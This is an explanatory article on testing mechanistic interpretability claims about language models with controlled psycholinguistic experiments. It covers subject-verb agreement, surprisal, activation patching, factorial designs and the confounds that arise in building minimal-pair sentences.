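# Testing mechanistic claims about language models with controlled psycholinguistic experiments

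## Minimal pairs, reading experiments and circuits

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After *The key to the cabinets*, the possible next words include *is* and *are*. Only *is* is grammatical, because an English verb matches its subject in number, and the subject here is *key*, not the nearer noun *cabinets*. If the model gives *is* a probability of 1/8 and *are* a probability of 1/32, the correct form is four times as probable as the wrong one, and the model passes by the usual scoring.

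Psycholinguists, who study by experiment how people produce and understand language, have used sentences like this one for decades. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, now use the same sentences to test their claims that particular parts of a model pass the number of the subject on to the verb.

Passing on one sentence is weak evidence about how the model got there. Here are the verbs that four simple rules would produce after the four beginnings that *key* and *cabinet* allow:

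| Beginning | Match the subject | Match the nearest noun | Always singular | Plural if any noun is plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | is | are |

A tester needs both beginnings to tell all four rules apart. With only *The key to the cabinets*, the tester could not distinguish the grammatical rule from a blanket bias towards singular verbs. With only *The keys to the cabinet*, the tester could not distinguish it from the rule that uses a plural verb whenever either noun is plural.

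A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. For example, one sentence might begin *The key to the cabinets* and the other *The keys to the cabinets*. An attractor (some papers write "distractor") is a noun like *cabinets* that is not the subject but can cause the verb to agree with it instead.

Ordinary text is a poor substitute for minimal pairs. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95 percent of the subject-verb dependencies in Wikipedia contain no attractor, so a model can score well on such text with a crude rule. Carelessly constructed sentences have the same weakness. Linzen recalls a network that could tell *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* from the ungrammatical *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* A bigram model, which predicts each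 word from only the word before it, can also do this because *who is* is more common than *who crying*, so the network's success does not show that it had learned syntax.

### Items, conditions and interactions

An experiment with only *key* and *cabinet* might pick up some oddity of those two words, so experimenters repeat the design with many sets of words. An item is one such set with all its versions of the sentence, and a condition is one combination of the factors under study. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts an agreement test for work on model internals. One item in the test contains *The author near the senators is good*, the same sentence with *are*, and *The authors near the senator* followed by either *is good* or *are good*. Each of these four sentences represents one condition, and the other items use different words in the same four conditions.

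A factorial design includes every combination of its factors. The classic example for agreement comes from Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, who wanted to know when speakers say things like *The key to the cabinets are*. Errors of this kind, where the verb takes its number from an attractor, go by the name of agreement attraction. Forty students listened to recorded beginnings of sentences, repeated each one aloud and finished it however they liked. There were 32 items. Each student heard every item in only one of its versions, mixed in with 56 plain phrases as filler, which makes the pattern harder to notice. (A language model that starts afresh on each sentence needs neither precaution.)

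The students made 63 agreement errors in 1,280 responses. Sorted by the number of the subject and the number of the second noun, a 2×2 design, they fall out like this:

| | Second noun singular | Second noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| Subject singular | 2 | 50 |
| Subject plural | 7 | 4 |

Making the second noun plural adds 48 errors after a singular subject and removes 3 after a plural one. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects, here 48 − (−3) = 51. Any theory on which a mismatching noun misleads speakers predicts some interaction in this table. It is harder to explain why a mismatching plural added 48 errors and a mismatching singular only 3.

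Bock and Miller also varied the length of the phrase, from *the cabinets* to *the ornate Victorian cabinets*, to test a rival explanation. The linguist Otto Jespersen had suggested in 1924 that speakers run out of mental energy to remember the subject's number when the verb comes long after it, which predicts more errors after long phrases. Mismatching nouns produced 28 errors in the short versions and 29 in the long ones. Both explanations fit the fact that people make mistakes, but varying the length distinguished between them. The rest of the method depends on using extra factors in this way.

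### Surprisal and reading time

Most psycholinguistic experiments of this kind measure reading and not speech. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and the computer records how long each word stays up. The corresponding measure for a model is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

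Surprisal is in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. In the opening example, *is* has probability 1/8, or 2 to the power −3, so its surprisal is 3 bits. *Are* has probability 1/32 and a surprisal of 5 bits. The agreement gap, which is the log probability of the correct form minus that of the incorrect one, is therefore 2 bits. When a model splits a word into several pieces, the word's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its pieces, because logarithms turn products into sums.

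The assumption that connects a model's surprisal to human reading time is called a linking hypothesis. The usual one is that reading time increases linearly with surprisal. The reasoning, given in *Sentence Processing* (Wagers and Dillon, 2025), is that surprisal indexes how much a word should make a rational reader revise their beliefs about the sentence's structure.

Attraction occurs in reading too. People read *were* faster in *The key to the cabinets were rusty* than in *The key to the cabinet were rusty*, although both are ungrammatical. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) looked for the same effect in eleven language models, using 24 items in eight conditions of the type *The slogan on the poster(s) unsurprisingly was/were designed*. Surprisal averaged 5.5 bits for grammatical verbs and 11.3 bits for ungrammatical ones,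 or probabilities of roughly 1 in 45 and 1 in 2,500. With a singular subject and the wrong verb *were*, changing *poster* to *posters* lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making the error about five times as probable.

Garden-path sentences pose a different difficulty because they first suggest a reading that a later word rules out. In *After the politician signed the bill was...*, most readers take *the bill* to be what the politician signed. They slow down at *was*, which forces *the bill* to be the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, stopped the sentence after *bill* and compared the probability of a comma, which fits the first reading, with that of *was*, which fits the second. For controls, they changed only the verb, using *rejected*, which needs an object and so allows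 only the comma after *bill*, and *arrived*, which takes no object and so forces *the bill* to begin a new clause.

A researcher who only wants to know how a model works does not need human reading times or the linking hypothesis. In that case, psycholinguistics contributes the sentences and rival explanations that people have already worked out in detail.

### The parts of a transformer

Virtually all modern language models are transformers, as Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language*. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own position. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. At the start, this vector represents little more than the token itself. The model's layers then add to each vector in turn, and the running total is called the residual stream.

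Two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), add to the vector at each position. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and those before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current vector. An MLP uses only the vector at the current position. Each of its thousands of neurons measures how far that vector points in one particular direction and, depending on the result, adds a multiple of another fixed vector.

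After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is why many papers on model internals report a logit difference where a psycholinguist would report a difference in surprisal.

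This layout limits the possible explanations of agreement. In *The key to the cabinets*, the model predicts the verb at the position of *cabinets*, three positions after the subject. Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must carry the number of *key* forward, either directly or through the words in between. Arora and colleagues add that the residual stream is a bottleneck, so whatever reaches the output must be present at some position in every layer. An experimenter can therefore look for the subject's number layer by layer.

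### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, the claim might be that one attention head copies the subject's number to the last position, and that a neuron in a later layer responds to the copy by raising the logits of plural verbs. The components can be heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes on a given input) from a few active units at a time. These units are the features, and researchers often find them easier to interpret than neurons.

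Definitions of a circuit differ on whether it must be minimal, which affects how claims about it can be tested. Hanna and Mueller define a circuit as the minimal subset that recovers the whole model's performance on a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remark that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest one. Finding an unnecessary component would refute the claim that a circuit is minimal, but not the weaker claim that it recovers the model's performance.

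Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes the component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the value the same component had on another input.

1. Run the model on *The keys to the cabinets* and save all its activations. The logit of *are* should be higher than that of *is*.
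2. Run it on *The key to the cabinets*. Now *is* should be ahead.
3. Run *The key to the cabinets* again, but after an early layer overwrite the vector at the position of *key* with the saved vector from the position of *keys*. Let the rest of the computation proceed as normal.
4. Compare the logits of *is* and *are* with those from the second run. If *are* has overtaken *is*, the vector at that place carried information about number that the model goes on to use.
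5. Repeat for other positions, layers and components.

Patching at the initial *The* can have no effect, since the two sentences are identical up to that point. At *cabinets*, patching an early layer should have little effect, because the model has not yet copied the subject's grammatical number to that position, while patching a late layer should have a large one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls the three runs the clean, corrupted and patched runs.

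*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that, in a real model, patching activations at the subject noun in early layers strongly shifted the predicted verb to match the number of the noun patched in. Attention heads in layer 13 carried the number information to the last position, and finer patching singled out one of them. Further up the model, one MLP neuron receives that head's output. When the subject is singular, the head's output pushes the neuron's activation below zero, and the neuron then promotes singular verb forms.

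Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with the prompt *The Colosseum is in*. Patching from *The Louvre is in* locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the prompt locates those that represent the language. In the agreement case, a component that registers only that a verb should come next will have nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, however important it is for producing a sentence. If the two sentences also differ in a way nobody noticed, patching will reveal components that respond to that difference too, and the researcher may label a component "subject number" when it tracks something else.

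### From counting errors to changing activations

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied the agreement test to neural networks. They used a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes a sentence word by word and carries a single state forward. Trained on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural, it erred in 0.83 percent of cases. With a singular subject, the error rate was 0.4 percent when no noun intervened and 6.5 percent when the last intervening noun was an attractor. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not sufficient training for agreement.

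Gulordava and colleagues overturned that conclusion about two years later, in 2018. As *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts, they showed that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word reached high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, then adopted the full factorial experiment, with items, conditions, surprisal and tests for interactions. One of their garden-path designs used 32 items like *When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle*. They varied whether a comma follows the first verb and whether that verb can take an object (*scratched*) or cannot (*struggled*). The garden-path effect is the surprisal at *took off* without the comma minus the surprisal with it. All four of their networks showed the effect, but it was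 reliably smaller after verbs like *struggled* in only two, both LSTMs with large training sets. This interaction is more informative than the basic effect, because a network could show the basic effect merely by being sensitive to commas, but it must use the type of verb to show the interaction.

Transformers have since replaced those networks, but researchers kept the experimental designs and began to combine them with interventions. Arora and colleagues complained in *CausalGym* that psycholinguists had tested language models extensively while neglecting their mechanisms, and that interpretability researchers had tried out their methods on one-off datasets. Their benchmark turns existing psycholinguistic test suites into templates that generate many minimal pairs across 29 tasks. They kept only pairs in which both sentences are grammatical, such as *The author near the senators* → *is*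 and *The authors near the senators* → *are*, to trace how a change in the input becomes the right change in the output. Researchers still often study agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches attention heads to compare agreement across languages, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) lists individual neurons and one attention head as the agreement circuit of Pythia-1b.

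Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and sorted the methods by what they can establish. Behavioural tests are well controlled but don't reveal the mechanism. Probing, which trains a small classifier to recover a property such as grammatical number from the activations, can locate information but doesn't show that the model uses it. Mechanistic methods also intervene on the model's internals to test whether it does.

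Behaviour still matters when a researcher can patch a model's activations, because the patch is judged by its effect on behaviour. A transformer might show attraction, so that *are* is more probable after *The key to the cabinets* than after *The key to the cabinet*. The head that retrieves the subject's number may also give some weight to *cabinets* and retrieve a blend of singular and plural. Or that head may retrieve the number of *key* perfectly, while another component makes *are* more probable after any plural noun because the sequence is common in text. Both mechanisms could produce identical surprisals. A researcher could distinguish them by running the model on *The key to the cabinets* and replacing the head's output with its output on *The key to the cabinet*. The attraction would disappear if the head was its source and persist if it was not.

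So the behaviour alone does not decide between these circuits. It does refute a third claim, even without any patching, that the model's choice of verb depends on a circuit that responds only to the subject's number. Whether a result on sentences bears on a claim about components seems to depend on how much the claim implies about behaviour, and circuit claims are often vague about this.

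## Turning a circuit claim into a prediction that can fail

Suppose a paper reports that an attention head "encodes the number of the subject". This could mean that a classifier can predict the number from the head's output, that the model relies on the head when it chooses the verb, or that the model has no other way to pass the number to the verb. A claim with several readings is hard to test, because a result that refutes one may not refute the others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what the reported procedures could establish. Readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to bad experiments.

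### Four strengths of claim

Imagine a language model with an attention head called H. The head, the model and all their numbers are invented. A researcher could make at least four claims about H, each harder to establish than the one above it:

| Type of claim | Version for head H | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Where information sits | H's output contains the subject's number | No classifier can recover the number from H's output for nouns outside its training set |
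| What a component does | The model uses H to pass the subject's number to the verb | With H's output removed, the verb depends on the subject as much as before |
| Which algorithm the parts implement | H finds the subject by its grammatical role and copies its number | H copies the first noun's number even when that noun is not the subject |
| How far the claim extends | Every training run of this model develops a head like H | One run agrees correctly without such a head |

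Claims about where a model represents information are the easiest to overinterpret. A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, and Millière warns that the probe may also have learned to reconstruct the information from irrelevant cues. To address this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on shuffled labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The gap between its scores on the real and shuffled labels indicates how much it extracts from the model. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a simple classifier can miss information in a complicated format.

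Testing a claim about function requires an intervention. If patching head H changes the verb, H is sufficient to shift the output. H may still not be necessary, because another head could have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues list inferring necessity from sufficiency among the common gaps between evidence and claim.

Many studies stop after locating a component with a causal effect. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that this does not explain what the component computes. For example, researchers found layers of a GPT model that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers did not edit the facts as expected. A step-by-step account of the computation might have predicted this failure.

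How far a claim about one model extends to others depends on which property is supposed to stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways that heads in two models could correspond. They could perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, sit in the same position, relate to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. He studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia model sizes. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps in all sizes, but their positions varied much more. His data would therefore have supported a claim about when such heads develop better than a claim about which layer holds them. Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do. For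 grammatical agreement, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports a one-dimensional component shared by six models.

### The arithmetic of one claim

The claim about function is the one that most circuit papers make, and a little algebra turns it into a prediction. Let S be +1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, and let A be the same for the attractor. Suppose that the log-odds of a singular verb over a plural one, log P(*is*) − log P(*are*), follow the equation

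L = aS + bA + c, with a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0.5.

Here a is the effect of the subject, b is the effect of the attractor, and c is a constant preference for singular verbs. After *The key to the cabinets*, L is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which makes *is* about 12 times as probable as *are*. After *The key to the cabinet*, L is 4.5, which makes *is* about 90 times as probable. With plural subjects, L is −1.5 before a singular attractor and −3.5 before a plural one. L has the correct sign in all four conditions, so accuracy is perfect even though the model clearly shows attraction.

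Suppose H carries the subject's number and nothing else. Ablating it should set a to 0 and leave L = A + 0.5, which is 1.5 after a singular attractor and −0.5 after a plural one, whatever the subject's number. The ablated model would make the verb agree with the last noun rather than choose at random, so it would make errors in exactly the two conditions where the nouns differ in number.

H might be doing something else, of course. It could be a general "verb number" head that combines the numbers of both nouns and passes on the result. It could implement a last-noun heuristic by carrying only the attractor's number. Or it could produce a frequency bias, favouring singular verbs everywhere because they are common in text. Each possibility removes different terms from the equation when the researcher ablates H:

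| What H carries | Terms lost | key, cabinet | key, cabinets | keys, cabinet | keys, cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (H intact) | none | 4.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Subject number only | aS | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| General verb number | aS + bA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last noun's number | bA | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Frequency bias | c | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The usual summary scores do not distinguish all four hypotheses. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent whether H carries the subject's number or general verb number, and it stays at 100 percent under the other two hypotheses. The average agreement gap follows the same pattern, dropping from 3 to 0 in the first two cases and staying at 3 in the others. A researcher who reports that "ablating H destroys agreement" based on either score has therefore not shown that H carries the subject's number. Reporting the results for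 each condition separately distinguishes all four hypotheses.

### What behaviour alone cannot distinguish

Before the ablation, all four versions of the model produce the same row of numbers. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) applies Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence to such cases. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, which is all that matching behaviour establishes. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

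In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the transformers do this by sorting the list and two by counting. From each one, Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm. All 600 models scored at least 96 percent, but their internal representations still showed which algorithm they used. The sorting models resembled one another far more than they resembled the counting models.

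More test inputs would not have helped much there, since sorting and counting are both correct ways to do the task. With agreement, better sentences often do help, because some of the rules a model might use are wrong. But we cannot tell from those sentences whether one head combines the two nouns or two heads carry one noun each.

Psychologists have tried to infer more from behaviour by looking for additive effects. In the invented model, the attractor changes the log-odds by 2 units after either subject, so the effects of subject and attractor are additive. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* argues that such a pattern in human reaction times supports two distinct processes that an experimenter can modify separately, though not necessarily two successive stages. The inference seems weaker for a transformer, because a single attention head that mixes information from the two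 nouns in fixed proportions would also produce additive effects.

### The intervention as another factor

The remedy is to treat the intervention as one more factor in the experiment, alongside the number of the subject and the number of the attractor. Every item then appears in eight cells, four with H intact and four with H ablated. Let I be 0 when H is intact and 1 when it is ablated. The claim that H carries only the subject's number becomes

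L = 3S − 3(I × S) + A + 0.5,

and the claim that it carries general verb number becomes

L = 3S − 3(I × S) + A − (I × A) + 0.5.

The products are interactions between the intervention and a condition. Both claims predict an interaction with the subject's number (S), but only the second also predicts one with the attractor's number (A). The key test of the subject-number claim is therefore whether the intervention has a large interaction with S and none with A.

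Averaging the four log-odds can hide the effect of the ablation. If H carries the subject's number, ablating it lowers L by 3 for singular subjects and raises L by 3 for plural ones, so the average stays at 0.5. Of the four possibilities in the table, only the frequency bias changes this average. The agreement gap avoids this cancellation because it reverses the sign of L for plural subjects, which makes its average equal to a. Reversing the sign for plural attractors instead gives an average of b.

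Sternberg (1999) calls the general pattern selective influence. Two parts of a process are separately modifiable if one factor changes only the first part and another factor changes only the second. Ideally, for agreement, ablating H would remove the subject's pull but not the attractor's, and ablating some other head would do the opposite. Finding both effects would rule out an alternative explanation that applies to all ablation studies, that the intervention merely damages the model. General damage that halved every term would leave L = 1.5S + 0.5A + 0.25. The subject's pull would fall, as expected if the claim about H is true, but the attractor's pull and the constant would fall too.

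A control intervention helps with the same worry. The researcher ablates a different head in the same layer and checks that H matters more. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against inferring this kind of difference from two separate tests. If ablating H has a significant effect (p = 0.03) and ablating the control head does not (p = 0.08), the two effects could still be nearly the same size. The researcher should test the difference between them directly, which is again an interaction. Researchers often skip this test. In a survey of biology papers, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who asked whether the sexes respond differently to a treatment tested the interaction only 29 percent of the time.

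### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose the researcher ablates H and gets 3.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5. These numbers fit L = 2S + A + 0.5. The subject's coefficient has fallen from 3 to 2 rather than to 0, so the prediction has failed, but it is less clear what the failure refutes.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with background assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, something in the group is false, but the experiment does not show which. For H there are at least four suspects:

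- **The circuit.** A second head may carry the rest of the subject's number. Ablating both heads should then bring a to 0.
- **The linking hypothesis.** The prediction assumed that log-odds change in proportion to the signal that H delivers. A later neuron might saturate, so that a weak signal from elsewhere has nearly the full effect. Scaling H's output down in steps would reveal a curve instead of a straight line.
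- **The materials.** Some items may begin with *This key* or *These keys*, so that the determiner gives away the number by another route. The failure should then disappear in items that begin with *The*.
- **The intervention.** The researcher may have ablated H only at the last word, although it had already copied the subject's number to an earlier one. Ablating H at every position would test this.

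An intervention can also make a true claim look false. If H adds the subject's number plus a constant 2 in favour of singular verbs, setting its output to zero removes both and leaves L = A − 1.5, which is negative in every condition. The ablated model then always prefers a plural verb, and a researcher who had predicted a last-noun rule would report a failure, even though a is 0 and b is 1, as the claim requires. Replacing H's output with its mean over the four conditions would have kept the constant and produced the expected verbs. Predicting the coefficients is therefore safer than predicting the winning verb. For real circuits, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites findings that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, and that patching part of an activation can work through pathways that are normally dormant.

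An ablation with no effect is especially hard to interpret. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, point out that the information may be spread over many components rather than missing from the model. They want papers to list their assumptions and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For activation patching, the assumptions are that the circuit includes every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway, and that the chosen metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Their larger audit of 30 papers adds little on this point because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue.

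The history of astronomy suggests that researchers cannot rescue every circuit claim by blaming another assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet was found, and general relativity later explained the orbit. Blaming an assumption was reasonable in both cases because the replacement made a prediction of its own. Someone who blames a second head for the failed ablation of H should likewise find that head.

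### Fixing the assumptions in advance

Researchers can do much of this work before they see the results. Li and Sreedhar (2026) give an unusually strict example in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained small transformers and tracked the rule that the next pronoun after *Sue cried because* should be *she*. This was the conflict condition, since *he* is more common overall. In the agree condition, *Tom cried because*, the rule also favors *he*. One model trained on ordinary web text reached 94 percent on conflict items early in training, then lost the rule and fell to nearly zero, though it kept the construction and still got the agree items right.

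Li and Sreedhar wrote down every threshold and prediction before reading the relevant data. They also set two conditions under which a prediction would count as neither passed nor failed. If their internal measure, the average log-probability of *she* minus that of *he*, never reached 0.5 in a run, they treated it as too weak to use there. Their intervention replaced *she* with *he* after girls' names in the training text, and if the edited text harmed unrelated abilities, they treated the result as void.

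Under these rules, they did not count one of their three editing rates as a success. It destroyed the pronoun rule as predicted, but it also harmed two unrelated abilities in two of the three runs. They also predicted that the internal measure would cross zero just as the behaviour collapsed. It did, to within 100 training steps, but only two of the three runs support the prediction, because the other had failed the first condition. They reported that another prediction failed outright. They had predicted that all models would end below 50 percent on conflict items, but one web-trained model ended at 77 percent.

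A similar plan for H might read as follows, with thresholds as invented as the head:

1. Before the first layer, replace the subject's vector with that of the same noun in the other number. This amounts to changing the word, so a should go from 3 to about −3. If it does not, the code is faulty and nothing below counts.
2. Ablate H. Average surprisal on ordinary text must not rise by more than 2 percent, or the intervention is too destructive to interpret.
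3. With H ablated, a must fall below 0.5.
4. With H ablated, b must stay between 0.75 and 1.25.
5. With a control head from the same layer ablated, a must stay above 2.5.

The first step is a positive control, a test that gives a known result if the equipment works. Vilas and colleagues suggest a more demanding control, trying the whole method on a system of known design. A researcher could hand-code one small transformer with a subject-number head and another with a general verb-number head, then check that the analysis tells them apart. Vilas and colleagues also borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosophy of science. A test is severe if it would probably reveal that the proposed mechanism was absent. A plan with only step 3 would not be severe, because a general verb-number head passes it too. Step 4 excludes that head. It sets a range because failing to detect a change in b, perhaps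 with too few items, would not show that b had stayed the same.

As *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, a claim that misses a numerical threshold set in advance has failed in a specific way, and its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. If *a* fell only to 2, the researcher could still say that H contributes to agreement, but would have to present this as a new claim.

Even perfect results on all five steps would not rule out a rival explanation. In *The key to the cabinets* the subject is also the first noun, so a head that copies the first noun's number would produce exactly the results predicted for H. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a neuron studied on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent either property, and the only way to tell which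 is to test it on sentences where one property appears without the other.

The researcher should therefore hold some conditions back while searching for the circuit. *Near the cabinets the key* is a suitable one because its subject is the second noun. If H copies the subject's number, ablating it should remove the effect of changing *key* to *keys*. If H copies the first noun's number, ablating it should leave that effect unchanged and remove any effect of changing *cabinets* to *cabinet*.

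## Building sentences that vary only one thing

To test head H, a researcher needs sentences in which the number of the subject changes and nothing else does. Real words don't quite allow this. Changing *key* to *keys* also changes how common the word is, and in some models how many tokens it takes up. Most of the work goes into finding such side effects, then removing them or balancing them across conditions so that they cancel. It is easiest in this order:

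1. Choose the contrast. Name the property that will vary and the rival rules that the sentences must tell apart, such as agreement with the nearest noun.
2. Write the items, either one by one or with a template such as *The [noun] near the [noun]* and a list of words for each slot.
3. Add control conditions, so that every rival rule predicts the wrong verb somewhere.
4. Match the words. Use each noun in both numbers and each verb after both kinds of subject.
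5. Run everything through the tokeniser of the model under study and drop words that it splits differently in the two versions.
6. Score the set with models too simple to represent grammar, and rewrite it if they do well.
7. Freeze the set. Save the sentences, and the rules for excluding any of them, before running the model under study.

Building controlled sentence pairs is laborious. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs for each of nine constructions, using only words among the 3,000 most frequent in both of the corpora they were comparing. They then checked the pairs by hand in two rounds, revising unnatural word combinations and verbs that work both with and without an object.

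### Confounds and their remedies

A confound is an unintended difference that accompanies the intended one. These are the usual ones for agreement and garden-path sentences:

| Confound | How it arises | How it shows | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | One condition has rarer words | Surprisal differs before the critical word | Reuse the same words in every condition |
| Base rate of verb forms | *Is* is more common than *are* | The model leans towards *is* after both kinds of subject | Compare the same verb after singular and plural subjects |
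| Distance | The attractor phrase also separates subject and verb | Errors rise even when the extra noun matches the subject | Compare *to the cabinets* with *to the cabinet*, not with no phrase at all |
| Absolute position | The subject is always the second word | A rule about the second word scores near 100 percent | Add adjectives and opening phrases |
| Word before the verb | The attractor stands next to the verb | A model that sees only a few words makes the same errors | Put the same adverb before the verb in every condition |
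| Plausibility | Only the subject could do what the verb describes | Accuracy falls when random nouns replace the originals | Use *is* and *are*, or verbs that suit both nouns |
| Split tokens | The tokeniser cuts up the plural but not the singular | The two versions differ in length | Use nouns that are single tokens in both numbers |
| Ambiguous verbs | The verb has a second use, or doubles as a noun | Native speakers disagree about which sentence is correct | Replace the verb |
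| Missing comma | The control has a comma that the garden-path sentence lacks | The effect is just as large after verbs that take no object | Vary the verb and the comma separately |
| Training data | Published test sentences, or people's own agreement errors, occur in the training text | Results on famous items differ from results on new ones | Search the text, write new items or invent words |

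Word frequency usually has little effect on accuracy. The best-known collection of minimal pairs, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, generated from templates and a vocabulary of about 3,000 words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) generated all 67 sets again with common, rare and very rare words. Very rare words made the sentences much less probable, but they lowered the accuracy of seven base models by only 0.6 to 2.6 points compared with common words. Both sentences in a pair usually contain the same rare words, so the penalty cancels. It doesn't cancel when the correct choice depends on the properties of a particular verb. Accuracy fell by 14 points on a set that pairs sentences like *These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman* with versions like *These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman*. Frequency may also affect which circuit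 a researcher finds, even where accuracy barely changes.

With an attractor inside a relative clause, rare words raised agreement accuracy by 9 points, from 65.5 percent. White and Arase suspect that common words make some sentences ambiguous. *The man bags*, for instance, can be about a man who bags something or about bags for men. Warstadt and colleagues mention a similar problem with *boast*, which normally takes no object but does in *The spa boasts 10 pools*. The practical remedy is to have native speakers judge the sentences, as White and Arase did with three speakers and 720 pairs. In the sets where models had done worse with rare words, accuracy fell by 6.7 points between common and very rare words. When they kept only pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, the fall was 4.2 points, more than a third smaller.

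The distance between subject and verb is easy to overlook. Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 did 22 points worse at agreement when there was an attractor. But their examples compare *The sisters bake* with *The sisters of Cheryl bake*, where the attractor also adds words between subject and verb, so the 22 points may include an effect of those extra words. Comparing *to the cabinet* with *to the cabinets* keeps the distance the same.

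Researchers can cancel out the verb's frequency by comparing the probability of *are* after *The keys* with its probability after *The key*. The words after the verb can also bias the comparison. If *are numerous* is far more common than *is numerous*, a model can assign *The cats are numerous* a higher probability than *The cats is numerous* even if it doesn't assign *are* a higher probability than *is* after *cats*. Scoring only the verb removes this bias.

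A model could use plausibility instead of grammar to find a verb's subject. In Linzen's example, *The dogs playing in the neighborhood park* is followed by *bark* or *barks*, and parks don't bark. To remove this clue, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, which would turn the example into something like *The ideas rowing in the lamp economy*. Their networks did worse on such sentences, but not drastically, so the networks probably used both grammar and meaning.

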